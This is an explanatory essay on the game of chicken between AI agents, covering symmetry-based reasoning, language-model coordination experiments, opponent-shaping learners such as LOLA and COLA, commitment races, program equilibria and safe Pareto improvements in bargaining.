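In chicken, choosing the equilibrium that stands out leads to the wrong one. Swapping the drivers turns "A goes, B yields" into "B goes, A yields", so neither of these stands out. Only the mixed equilibrium is unchanged by the swap, and in it the drivers sometimes crash. A focal point helps only if it distinguishes between the drivers, as arrival order does. If both choose "go straight" because it is listed first, they crash.

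### Reasoning from symmetry

Two drivers who are exactly alike might rely on their similarity instead of looking for a difference. If both reason the same way about the same payoff table, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Either both yield or both go straight, so each yields. Anatol Rapoport made this argument for the prisoner's dilemma in 1966. Douglas Hofstadter arrived at it independently and called it superrationality.

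Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, extend the argument to players who can randomise. In what they call a co-action equilibrium, each player chooses the probability that gives the best average payoff if the other player uses it too. If both drivers go straight with probability q, each averages

(1 - q)²R + q(1 - q)(T + S) + q²P

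In the running example, each driver averages -10q², which is highest when q is 0, so both yield and get 0. Sasidevan and Sinha show that both players always yield in chicken if 2R is at least T + S. The running example only just meets this condition, because 2R and T + S are both 0. If a driver who went straight against a yielder got 2 instead of 1, each driver would average q - 11q², and the best q would be 1/22. The drivers would then crash about once in 480 encounters.

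A co-action reasoner predicts that the other agent will choose as it does, and this prediction can be wrong. The universalising rule leads to the same choices without predicting what the other agent will do.

Both agents yielding is not a Nash equilibrium, and critics ask why a driver who expects the other to yield wouldn't go straight and get the payoff of 1. A defender would reply that if this reasoning persuades one driver, it will persuade both, and they will crash. According to Sasidevan and Sinha, the game theorist Ken Binmore objected that arguments like Hofstadter's rule out every outcome in which the players act differently, which turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha answer, correctly, that co-action players who randomise can end up taking different actions. But they still assume that both players choose the same probability, so Binmore could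 make the same objection to that assumption.

If one accepts the reasoning, even a small chance of meeting a copy justifies yielding. Suppose A thinks there is a chance c that B will do whatever A does, and that B will otherwise yield. Going straight has an average payoff of -10c + (1 - c), while yielding has an average payoff of 0, so A should yield if c is above 1/11, or about 9%.

It is hard to know whether another agent is similar enough to count as a copy. DiGiovanni points out that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a whole decision procedure. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations, and so reach different conclusions.

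Real copies can have the opposite problem, where both yield and block each other. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. They note that this caution works very well with assertive human drivers but causes deadlock when both cars are cautious.

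### Copies of a language model playing chicken

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a language model can coordinate in a single round without communicating. They used two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

In the two-player part, each copy saw the payoff table and was told to maximise its own reward and that the other player was running the same model. It answered with a probability for each action, and Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the expected joint payoff from the two answers. The games had between two and ten actions per player and came from seven scored families, including chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters rotated the action labels so that a model couldn't appear to coordinate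 just by favouring the first option. They ran 12 to 30 trials of each two-player game and further tests with teams, about 53,000 games in total.

They converted each joint payoff a into a score s between -1 and 1:

- If a is at least N, s = (a - N) / (O - N).
- If a is below N, s = (a - N) / (N - W).

Here O and W are the joint payoffs in the best and worst cells of the table, and N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium. In the running example, O is 0, W is -20, and N is -0.2, which comes from the mixed equilibrium. The next table shows what the scores would mean in that game.

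| What the two copies do | Average payoff per copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 0 | 1 |
| One goes straight, the other yields | 0 | 1 |
| Each goes straight with probability 0.05 | -0.025 | 0.75 |
| Each goes straight with probability 0.1 | -0.1 | 0 |
| Each goes straight with probability 0.2 | -0.4 | -0.03 |
| Each goes straight with probability 0.5 | -2.5 | -0.24 |
| Both always go straight | -10 | -1 |

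A positive score therefore doesn't show that the copies played an equilibrium. Two copies that always yield get the highest possible score, although either could do better by going straight. Scores just below zero are also easy to misread, because copies that go straight with probability 0.2 score only 0.03 less than in the mixed equilibrium but crash four times as often.

The form of the answers also affects the score, because Sinishaw and colleagues score each trial before averaging. Suppose the copies express the mixed equilibrium by answering "certain to yield" in 90% of trials and "certain to go straight" in the other 10%. They score 1 unless they crash, so they average about 0.98. If they answered "10% straight" every time, they would score 0 for the same behaviour.

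In chicken, the two hosted models were the only group to score strongly above zero. The open-weight models scored near zero, with a low of -0.21, except for Gemma 3 12B (0.76) and DeepSeek-R1 14B (0.53).

The open-weight models did worst in anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different actions. Several scored below -0.5, including Gemma 3 12B, the best of them at chicken. Its copies may tend to choose the same action, which would explain both results. In chicken they can score well if both yield, but in an anti-coordination game they fail if they choose the same action. Gemma's copies may therefore score well in chicken because they are cautious, without working out which of them should go first.

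The hosted models did well even when the copies had to choose different actions. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven game families. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four families, including chicken and anti-coordination. It scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which were the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and battle of the sexes (where players want to match but prefer different outcomes).

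These results depend on whether anything distinguished the copies from each other. Sinishaw and colleagues write in their methods that they queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2", but in their discussion they say that the copies had no player index to break the tie. The paper doesn't print the prompts, so readers can't tell which is right. If the prompts gave each copy its number, both could have used a convention such as "Player 1 goes first". If nothing distinguished the copies, their choices could differ only by chance. In a simple two-action game that rewards any mismatch equally, they would then differ in at most half of trials, for an average score of at most 0. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, which is hard to explain unless something in the prompt or the table gave the copies different roles.

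The gap between hosted and open-weight models was large in chicken and anti-coordination, but small or reversed in games where players do well by matching. Sinishaw and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models' abilities, because the hosted models also ran on different systems and for different numbers of trials. Size didn't predict performance among the open-weight models.

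The open-weight models also played games between two teams of two or three members. With two actions, every model scored above zero in games where each team had to reach a target number, but most scored below zero in several other families. With three actions, most scored below zero in nearly every family. The hosted models were left out because of the cost.

### Matching and taking roles

Language models do better when both players only need to choose the same thing. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had a list of options, and a pair earned points only if they chose the same one. The score was the chance that two randomly chosen respondents would agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers would score about 1.

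In Amsterdam, people who were trying to coordinate scored 1.85, Llama models 2.24 and Qwen models 1.92. In Nottingham, people scored 2.18, clearly better than a pool of seven models from different families, but Llama models on their own scored 2.50. Models from the same family give less varied answers, so a designer who tests an agent only with models from its own family may overestimate how well it will coordinate with others.

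The models sometimes missed options that stand out to people. Most people trying to coordinate on one of five times of the week chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to think like someone from Nottingham, nearly all of them chose Saturday night. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list.

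Aharon and colleagues also used a game with conflicting interests, closer to chicken. For each disc on a board, two players each decide which of them should get it. If they agree, the player they chose gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. The players differ visibly in their distance from each disc, and GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. When the models played against recorded human choices, the human side averaged 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B. Both models averaged about 28.5 themselves.

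Hayler and colleagues studied what happens when no option stands out, testing agents in nine games in which both players share a reward. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Alice can switch on a light as a signal, but they haven't agreed what it means. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal. This reduces their reward by 5 but guarantees them a total of 5.

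Without an agreed code, removing the wall is the sensible choice. But many models invented a code and treated it as obvious. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean the cat, so it did well with copies of itself. It failed with GPT-5.2, which took "light on" to mean the dog. In 100 games between copies of the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast ended with a reward of 0 or less 53% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 9% of the time.

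Telling the models that they were playing with a copy made them worse. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the rest, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Sinishaw and colleagues gave all their models the same kind of information and report no comparison without it, so the models' high scores don't show that knowing about the copy helped.

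One of Hayler and colleagues' games resembles the Waymo encounter. Two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel with a section wide enough for only one, and they have to swap places. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast always swapped in time, and copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games. But if both agents try to enter the narrow section, they lose only a turn and can try again, whereas in chicken they would crash.

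Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of shared principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to the prompts. Under these principles, agents should avoid arbitrary signals and any assignment of roles that the players could equally well reverse. In the cat and dog game, both models removed the wall every time and failures fell to zero. Separate developers could adopt such principles without sharing their models or agreeing on a plan for every game.

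The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, agents can reveal the answer in early rounds and establish a code for later ones. Without the principles, Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both models revealed the answer in every round and scored 50. In another game, where two agents had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, the principles raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each copy waited for the other to go first. In chicken, an agent following the same principles would have to reject "A goes first" because "B goes first" would work equally well, unless the designers had also agreed on a tie-breaker such as arrival order.

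## Acting when the other agent is modelling you

An accurate forecast can leave an agent worse off if the other agent knows about it. Suppose B knows that A predicts well and always plays its best response. B throws its steering wheel out of the window while A watches. A now knows that B will go straight, so A yields and gets -1, while B gets 1. If A had not been watching, B would have gained nothing by throwing out the wheel.

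B has made a commitment, which means it has fixed its action or policy in advance so that others must respond to it. The main objection to opponent modelling is that anyone who knows an agent responds to others can make it yield by committing, so the agent may do better by ignoring their choices. For example, a driver that follows the possibility rule from earlier always goes straight, and any modeller that recognises this has to give way.

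### Whether to model is itself a game of chicken

Suppose each designer must release either an ignorer or a modeller. An ignorer always goes straight. A modeller recognises ignorers and yields to them, and plays the mixed equilibrium against other modellers.

| | B models | B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **A models** | -0.1, -0.1 | -1, 1 |
| **A ignores** | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

The payoffs are in the same order as in chicken, so the designers face the same problem as the drivers. If x is the share of ignorers on the road, a modeller averages -x - 0.1(1 - x) and an ignorer averages (1 - x) - 10x. The two are equal when x is 1.1/10.1, or about 11%. At that point, ignorers crash into each other in about 1.2% of encounters and modellers in about 0.8%. The total crash rate is about 2%, twice the rate in the mixed equilibrium, and everyone averages about -0.2.

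The objection is therefore right only while ignorers, who profit from other people's modellers, make up no more than 11% of agents. Beyond that, a designer does better by releasing a modeller.

When modellers coordinate better with each other, the share of ignorers is slightly smaller. If modellers use a traffic light or arrival order, they average 0 instead of -0.1 against each other, which makes the payoff table the same as in the running example. The share of ignorers then settles at 10%, and crashes fall to 1% of encounters.

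### Commitment races

A commitment works only if the other agent sees it before making its own, so agents have a reason to commit early. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its research agenda on bargaining. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's, a situation researchers call a commitment race.

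The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose each driver can commit to going straight at any moment in the minute before they meet, and the other driver sees the commitment three seconds later. If both choose their moments at random, the first to commit usually wins, but in just under 10% of encounters they commit within three seconds of each other and crash. Each driver's average payoff is about -0.98, hardly better than always giving way.

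Committing at the start wins 95% of the time against a driver who commits at a random moment, with an average payoff of 0.45. If both drivers work this out, they both commit at the start and crash every time.

An agent can protect itself by following the policy it would have chosen before it learned of the other's commitment. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. If that policy is to go straight, a bully gains nothing by committing early. But DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that two updateless agents are playing ordinary simultaneous chicken, because neither responds to the other's commitment.

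### Learning with the other's learning in mind

Agents that learn can also pressure each other into changing their behaviour. Let a be A's probability of going straight and b be B's. A's average payoff is a - 10ab - b, which changes with a at a rate of 1 - 10b. A naive learner treats b as fixed, so it moves towards its best response to b.

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method from 2018, also accounts for how the opponent will learn. A LOLA agent calculates its payoff as if B had already taken a naive learning step, from b to b + η(1 - 10a), where the look-ahead rate η sets how large a step the agent expects.

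Suppose both drivers go straight half the time and A uses a look-ahead rate of 0.1. Three terms make up the change in A's behaviour:

- **The naive term** is 1 - 10 × 0.5 = -4, which pushes A towards yielding.
- **Anticipating B's step** adds 4, because A expects B's probability of going straight to fall from 0.5 to 0.1.
- **Shaping B's step** adds 6, because B's probability should fall further if A goes straight more often.

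The total is +6, so A goes straight more often, whereas a naive learner would have moved towards yielding. If B is naive, it yields more, and A ends up always going straight. But if B also uses LOLA, it makes the same calculation, and both drivers go straight increasingly often until they crash every time. Even then, each predicts that the other's probability of going straight is about to fall from 1 to 0.1.

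In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) ran experiments with agents that could predict each other's actions. Each agent learned how often to make a prediction and how to respond to it. Each had to act without predicting at least one time in a thousand, which stopped the two agents from predicting each other forever.

In Hutter's game of chicken, two drivers who yield get 30 each. A driver who goes straight while the other yields gets 40 and the other gets 0. If they crash, each loses 30. This game is more forgiving than the running example, since going straight is worthwhile as long as the other driver does so less than 25% of the time. The drivers' combined payoff is highest when both yield.

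Two naive learners never reached it. One learned always to go straight and the other always to yield, for an average of 20. Small differences at the start determined which learner went straight. If A is slightly more inclined to go straight, B has more reason to yield, which gives A more reason to go straight.

Opponent-aware learners could steer this process. The table gives the average payoff of a LOLA learner after 1,000 learning steps.

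| Own look-ahead rate | Opponent's rate 1 | Opponent's rate 3 | Opponent's rate 10 | Opponent's rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A learner with a lookahead rate of 3 usually makes one with a rate of 1 yield. But a learner with a rate of 10 gets nothing against one with a rate of 1, so looking further ahead doesn't always help. Hutter's explanation is that a learner with a high rate assumes the opponent will keep moving in the same direction for a long time, and this assumption becomes less accurate the further ahead the learner looks.

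Hutter repeated the contest between rates of 1 and 3 with SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), a variant of LOLA that limits the shaping term. The learner with the higher rate won again. Modelling how its opponent learns led it to move towards going straight without predicting the opponent's choice at all.

For a designer releasing a LOLA agent, a rate of 3 is the best choice, or within the margin of error of the best, against every opponent in the table. If two designers both choose it, their agents average 21.2, hardly more than naive learners. The same method works far better in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Two learners with a rate of 3 then average 29.8, close to the 30 they would get from constant cooperation, while naive learners always defect.

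Hutter calculated these results with exact formulas. The original versions of LOLA and SOS use a linear approximation of the effect of the opponent's next step. With this approximation and a high look-ahead rate, both learners could end up going straight and crashing, as in the worked example above. This happened even with SOS, which its designers built to prevent such "arrogant" behaviour.

One possible remedy is to correct LOLA's assumption that the opponent is naive. An agent could assume that its opponent uses LOLA, or that its opponent assumes the agent uses LOLA, and so on, much as in level-k reasoning. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sequence doesn't always converge. The paper's method, Consistent LOLA, trains two neural networks to produce a learning step for each agent that correctly takes the other's step into account.

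Willi and colleagues tested COLA on chicken with the running example's payoffs, except that a crash was worth -100. At high look-ahead rates, approximate LOLA and SOS agents crashed, while COLA agents swerved. But exact LOLA agents swerved too, even though they assumed a naive opponent, so the experiment doesn't show that consistent assumptions prevented the crash. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent learners can still behave arrogantly in a game where each player wants to raise its own number but both lose if the total is too high.

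COLA requires access to the opponent's payoffs, parameters and learning steps. Two cars from rival makers are unlikely to share these.

### Reading the other agent's code

Software agents might also read each other's code before they act. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example from 1984, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and neither player gains by submitting a different program.

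The chicken version yields to an exact copy and goes straight against everything else. Two copies get 0 each, and a player who submits any other program gets at most -1. Both yielding is therefore a program equilibrium, although not an equilibrium of ordinary chicken. But if the two programs differ even by a comment, both cars go straight and crash. The same mismatch in a prisoner's dilemma leads only to mutual defection. A designer could make the program yield to unfamiliar code instead, but then a rival could submit a program that always goes straight and get 1.

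Other programs respond to their opponent's predicted action instead of comparing code. Hutter describes one that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise copies the action it predicts its opponent will take. Two of these programs always cooperate with each other. In chicken, however, a program that copies a driver who always goes straight will almost certainly crash.

Doing the opposite of the predicted action doesn't solve the problem either. If two copies yield unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise do the opposite of what they predict, each goes straight about half the time. They make their predictions separately, so their actions are independent and they crash in about a quarter of encounters.

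*Modal Chicken*, an informal post, explores agents that act on mathematical proofs about each other. CarefulBot is meant to yield if and only if its opponent doesn't. AstuteBot goes straight if it can prove that its opponent would yield if the opponent proved that AstuteBot was going straight. The post compares them with SwerveBot, which always yields, and NerveBot, which never does. The table gives the payoffs in the running example if the post's claims are correct.

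| | SwerveBot | NerveBot | CarefulBot | AstuteBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CarefulBot** | 1 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| **AstuteBot** | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| **NerveBot** | 1 | -10 | 1 | 1 |

The post's author doubts the proofs, introducing the AstuteBot results with "If I didn't mess up" and conceding at the end that all of it may be nonsense. If the claims hold, neither CarefulBot nor AstuteBot ever crashes, and AstuteBot does at least as well as CarefulBot against every opponent in the table. But both lose to NerveBot, which doesn't read anything. A designer choosing between AstuteBot and NerveBot faces the same payoffs as in the running example.

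Two programs that can read each other's code can still crash, because each designer has to guess what the other will submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. In the chicken version, A's designer thinks B will probably go straight unless A's code reads "always go straight", in which case B will yield. The designer's best choice is then to submit that code, provided the designer is more than 82% sure of the guess and thinks B will always go straight if the guess is wrong. If B's designer makes the same guess about A, both submit "always go straight", and the cars crash.

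### Yielding only some of the time

An agent can make demands unprofitable without refusing all of them. Hutter illustrates this with an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split $10 either 5-5 or 8-2, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. The 8-2 offer earns the proposer more than the fair one only if the responder accepts it more than five times in eight. A naive responder always learns to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder can learn to refuse more often, because this gives the proposer a reason to offer 5-5.

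In the running example, suppose a fair payoff is 0 for each driver, and one driver, the demander, commits to going straight. If the other driver, the resister, yields with probability y, the demander's average payoff is 11y - 10.

| How often the resister yields | Demander's average | Resister's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | -1 |
| 10 times in 11 | 0 | -1.8 |
| 9 times in 11 | -1 | -2.6 |

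If the resister yields at most 10 times in 11, the demander gains nothing on average over the fair payoff. But when the resister yields exactly 10 times in 11, it loses an average of about 1.8 per demand instead of 1, because one demand in 11 ends in a crash. The resister does better with this policy than by always yielding if the policy leads more than about 45% of would-be demanders to settle for 0 each.

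Partial resistance works only if the resister makes its policy known before the demander commits. The resister must then stick to that policy even though always yielding would be better once the demander has committed, so partial resistance is a commitment too. Against an agent that ignores the resister's policy, partial resistance only adds to the resister's loss.

Whether demanding is profitable also depends on what other drivers do. If resisters yield 10 times in 11 and even a few other drivers always yield, a demander who can't tell the two groups apart still profits on average. If resisters yield only 9 times in 11, demanding stops being profitable once they make up half of all drivers, but a resister loses more from each demand that someone still makes.

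Drivers can also disagree about what is fair. If B arrived first and believes it is B's turn, B may think A deserves only -1. B then treats A's attempt to go first as a demand and yields at most 9 times in 11, even if A thought it was A's turn. That doubles the chance of a crash to 2 in 11.

### Limiting the cost of failed bargaining

Agents that can't agree on who should go first may still agree to make a disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' strategies that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory, but could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

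DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program, which sets out how it would otherwise bargain, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It makes a list of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players. This list can depend on how the other program makes its own.
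4. If the lists overlap, both programs play an outcome from the overlap, which they choose by a shared rule. Otherwise they play their defaults.

Suppose A and B both drive straight by default, which leads to a crash and a payoff of -10 each. If each will accept only going first, their lists of acceptable outcomes don't overlap, so they crash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the running example, every outcome except a crash is efficient, and the worst payoff among them is -1.

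To reach the minimum, A adds every outcome in which B gets exactly -1 and A gets at least -1. B does the same with the roles reversed. The lists now overlap at -1 each, so neither driver does worse than if it had yielded. They could achieve this payoff with a shared lottery with a 90% chance that both yield and a 10% chance that they crash.

A has a reason not to offer more. If A's list included both drivers yielding, B would get 0 when bargaining failed but -1 by letting A go first, so B would have less reason to let A go first. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the minimum can't be raised, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the end, they may finish only slightly above the minimum.

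The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The players know each other's payoffs and can use shared lotteries.
- Their programs can check how the other program would have responded to different code.
- Each player is certain that the other won't punish it for renegotiating or for adding these outcomes to its list.
- A player that is indifferent between a shorter and a longer list chooses the longer one.

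The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, lists several of these assumptions as open problems in its agenda. It also proposes to rework the paper's main algorithm, because the current version offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. That casts doubt on the assumption that nobody will punish the offer, which the guarantee of -1 depends on.

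A fallback can also encourage agents to demand more. Once each driver loses only 1 when bargaining fails, a driver that insists on going first gets 1 if the other yields and -1 if it doesn't, while a driver that yields gets 0 if the other also yields and -1 if it doesn't. Insisting is never worse and sometimes better. If both drivers make insisting their default, they get -1 every time, ten times the average loss in the mixed equilibrium. If they instead keep going straight in 10% of encounters, as they would without the fallback, their average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

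The agents must therefore bargain as if a crash still meant losing 10, and each must convince the other that it is doing so. The agenda describes two possible standards. Under the first, an agent must make the same demands it would have made if the other agent had not taken part. Under the second, it must make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. The agenda leaves open whether the second is necessary.

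### Whether capable agents would make compatible demands

Some people expect highly capable agents to avoid these problems, because a crash is bad for both sides and a clever agent would see that a fair agreement is better. Under what DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. His 2023 essay argues that this prevents conflict only if nearly all agents adopt the policy, or if the others choose their own policies in response to it.

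DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they would. A crash is always a mistake in hindsight, but an agent that is confident the other will yield may find the risk worth taking. Agents may also have to bargain before they become very good at it. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so two capable agents with different experiences could learn different methods. An agent that learned among drivers who always yield would go straight, while one that learned among ignorers would yield.

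In the comments on the essay, a reader called interstice disagreed, arguing that an agent might read the other's code and see that it will refuse an excessive demand, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni replied that an agent making a high demand can use the same argument, committing first and expecting the other to read its code and give in.

In the running example, both arguments are valid, and which one applies depends on the order of events. If the demander sees a commitment to resist before it has committed itself, it has no reason to go straight. If the resister sees the demand first, its best response is to yield. Greater intelligence doesn't determine who commits first, and it may make both agents quicker to commit.

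interstice also suggested leaving such problems to future AI systems, which should be good at solving them. DiGiovanni answered that early systems might enter commitment races before they had thought carefully about them, or that people might build bad commitments into them. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. His disagreement is with those who treat this as assured.

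## Testing whether a language-model agent models its opponent

Suppose a developer reports that its driving agent averages 0.9 per encounter in the running example. The agent may be forecasting other drivers well, or it may go straight every time and have met almost nobody else who does. To tell the difference, an assessor has to check the steps between what the agent has seen and what it earns. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, set these steps out as a chain:

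1. The history records both players' actions and the agent's payoffs in earlier rounds.
2. From the history, the agent forecasts the opponent's next action.
3. The agent works out its best response to the forecast.
4. It acts.
5. Its action and the opponent's action determine the payoff, which joins the history for the next round.

An agent can sometimes earn as good a payoff from a simple habit as from forecasting its opponent's choices. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker gets 1 if the actions match and -1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. One of the opponents follows win-stay, lose-shift, and a player that alternates between its two actions beats it in every round after the first. If the alternating player is hiding, for example, a seeker that has just lost switches to the hider's last action just as the hider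 switches away from it.

Alternating therefore scores at least 48 over 50 rounds. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, scored 48 in all 20 matches it played against this opponent in one of the two roles. Against an opponent that anticipates how other players learn, it averaged -13 as seeker and -16 as hider, compared with the 0 it would have averaged by tossing a coin.

### Asking for a prediction first

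A poor payoff doesn't prove that an agent failed to predict its opponent's moves. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict a partner's moves and still fail to act on the prediction.

Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, using 144 payoff tables with two actions per player. In each round, a model saw the payoffs and the history and answered with the letter F or J. The models did best when one outcome was best for both players, and also did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma. They did poorly when the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes.

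The good scores in the prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence of forecasting, since defecting is dominant in any single round. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. When the experimenters told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which maximised its own points. But when they told it that the partner sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round, so information about the partner could change its behaviour.

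Akata and colleagues looked at forecasting more closely in the battle of the sexes. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, gives a version of this game in which both players get nothing if they choose differently. If they match, the player whose favourite they chose gets 10 and the other gets 7. If the partner alternates between the two options, a player that follows the alternation averages 8.5 per round, while one that always picks its own favourite averages 5.

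GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between options, a pattern people often settle into themselves. Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern and found that it could predict the partner's choices but didn't use those predictions when choosing its own move. It coordinated better when they asked it to predict the partner's next move before choosing, a method called social chain-of-thought.

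The method can fail in chicken because it asks the model for B's most likely action instead of a probability. An agent that responds to the most likely action wrongly goes straight when B is between 10% and 50% likely to go straight. In the battle of the sexes with the payoffs above, a player should choose its favourite option if the partner is more than about 41% likely to choose that option too. This threshold is close to 50%, so the most likely action is usually a good enough guide. A designer using this method in chicken should ask the model for a percentage and tell it to compare the answer with the threshold.

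Later models coordinated better, but not uniformly. In repeated battle of the sexes, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already coordinated better than the others in the first round, when there was no history to learn from, so part of its success probably came from a shared default.

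### Opponents with known beliefs

To test the forecast itself, an experimenter needs to know what the opponent was going to do. Xie and colleagues therefore used computer programs as opponents. Three of them, ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, are named after theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. ToM0 learns how often the other player chooses each action. ToM1 and ToM2 model opponents that are also learning, ToM2 at a greater depth. In every round, the experimenter can read off the program's belief about the model's next action and the exact probability of the program's own next action.

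In live play, each model played each opponent in 20 matches of 50 rounds. Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on examples of good choices. When it played seeker against ToM2, it averaged -13.5 before this training and 2.3 afterwards. When it played hider, its average was -14.4 before and -1.2 afterwards. A player that tosses a coin also averages 0 against any opponent, give or take about 1.6 over 20 matches, so the training may simply have made the model harder to predict.

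Its forecasts support this suspicion. Xie and colleagues tested a version of the trained model on recorded matches, where its answers couldn't affect what happened next. They measured the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's forecast and the true probability. Training reduced the error from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering "50%" would have given 0.052.

A model can also forecast its opponent's action and then fail to choose the best response to that forecast. Xie and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to write down its prediction and its best reply before acting. The untrained model chose the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 of 1,000 as seeker, where it just had to match the predicted action. Training can fix this problem without improving the forecasts. After one kind of reinforcement learning, the model's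 predictions, best replies and actions agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were still worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

Xie and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B on the opponent's true action probabilities. When the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. But when they removed those details in a new set of matches, the trained model's error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained the model further with the details left out of half the examples, which reduced its error without them to 0.034. After the same amount of training with the details always present, that error was 0.049. The forecasts improved against ToM1 in both roles and got worse against ToM0.

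GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, was also better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. Given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the opponent's action probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, its reports of what the opponent believed had an error of 0.027 over 24 recorded matches, about twice the error of a constant guess (0.013). Its forecasts of the opponent's next action had an error of 0.059 when it was also asked for the opponent's belief and 0.064 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

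Xie and colleagues then took six recorded matches of ten rounds, left out the first round of each, and asked GPT-5.4 to forecast the opponent's move and choose its own in each of the remaining 54 rounds.

| Belief in the prompt | Choices that matched the best response | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own estimate | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 0.043 |
| The opponent's true belief | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 0.015 |

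True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so GPT-5.4 was using the content of the beliefs and not just responding to an extra line in the prompt. This didn't require deep reasoning, because a hider that learns the seeker expects the first action only has to choose the second. The test therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can act on a correct belief, but not that it can form one. It also covers only six matches, and none of these choices affected a live opponent.

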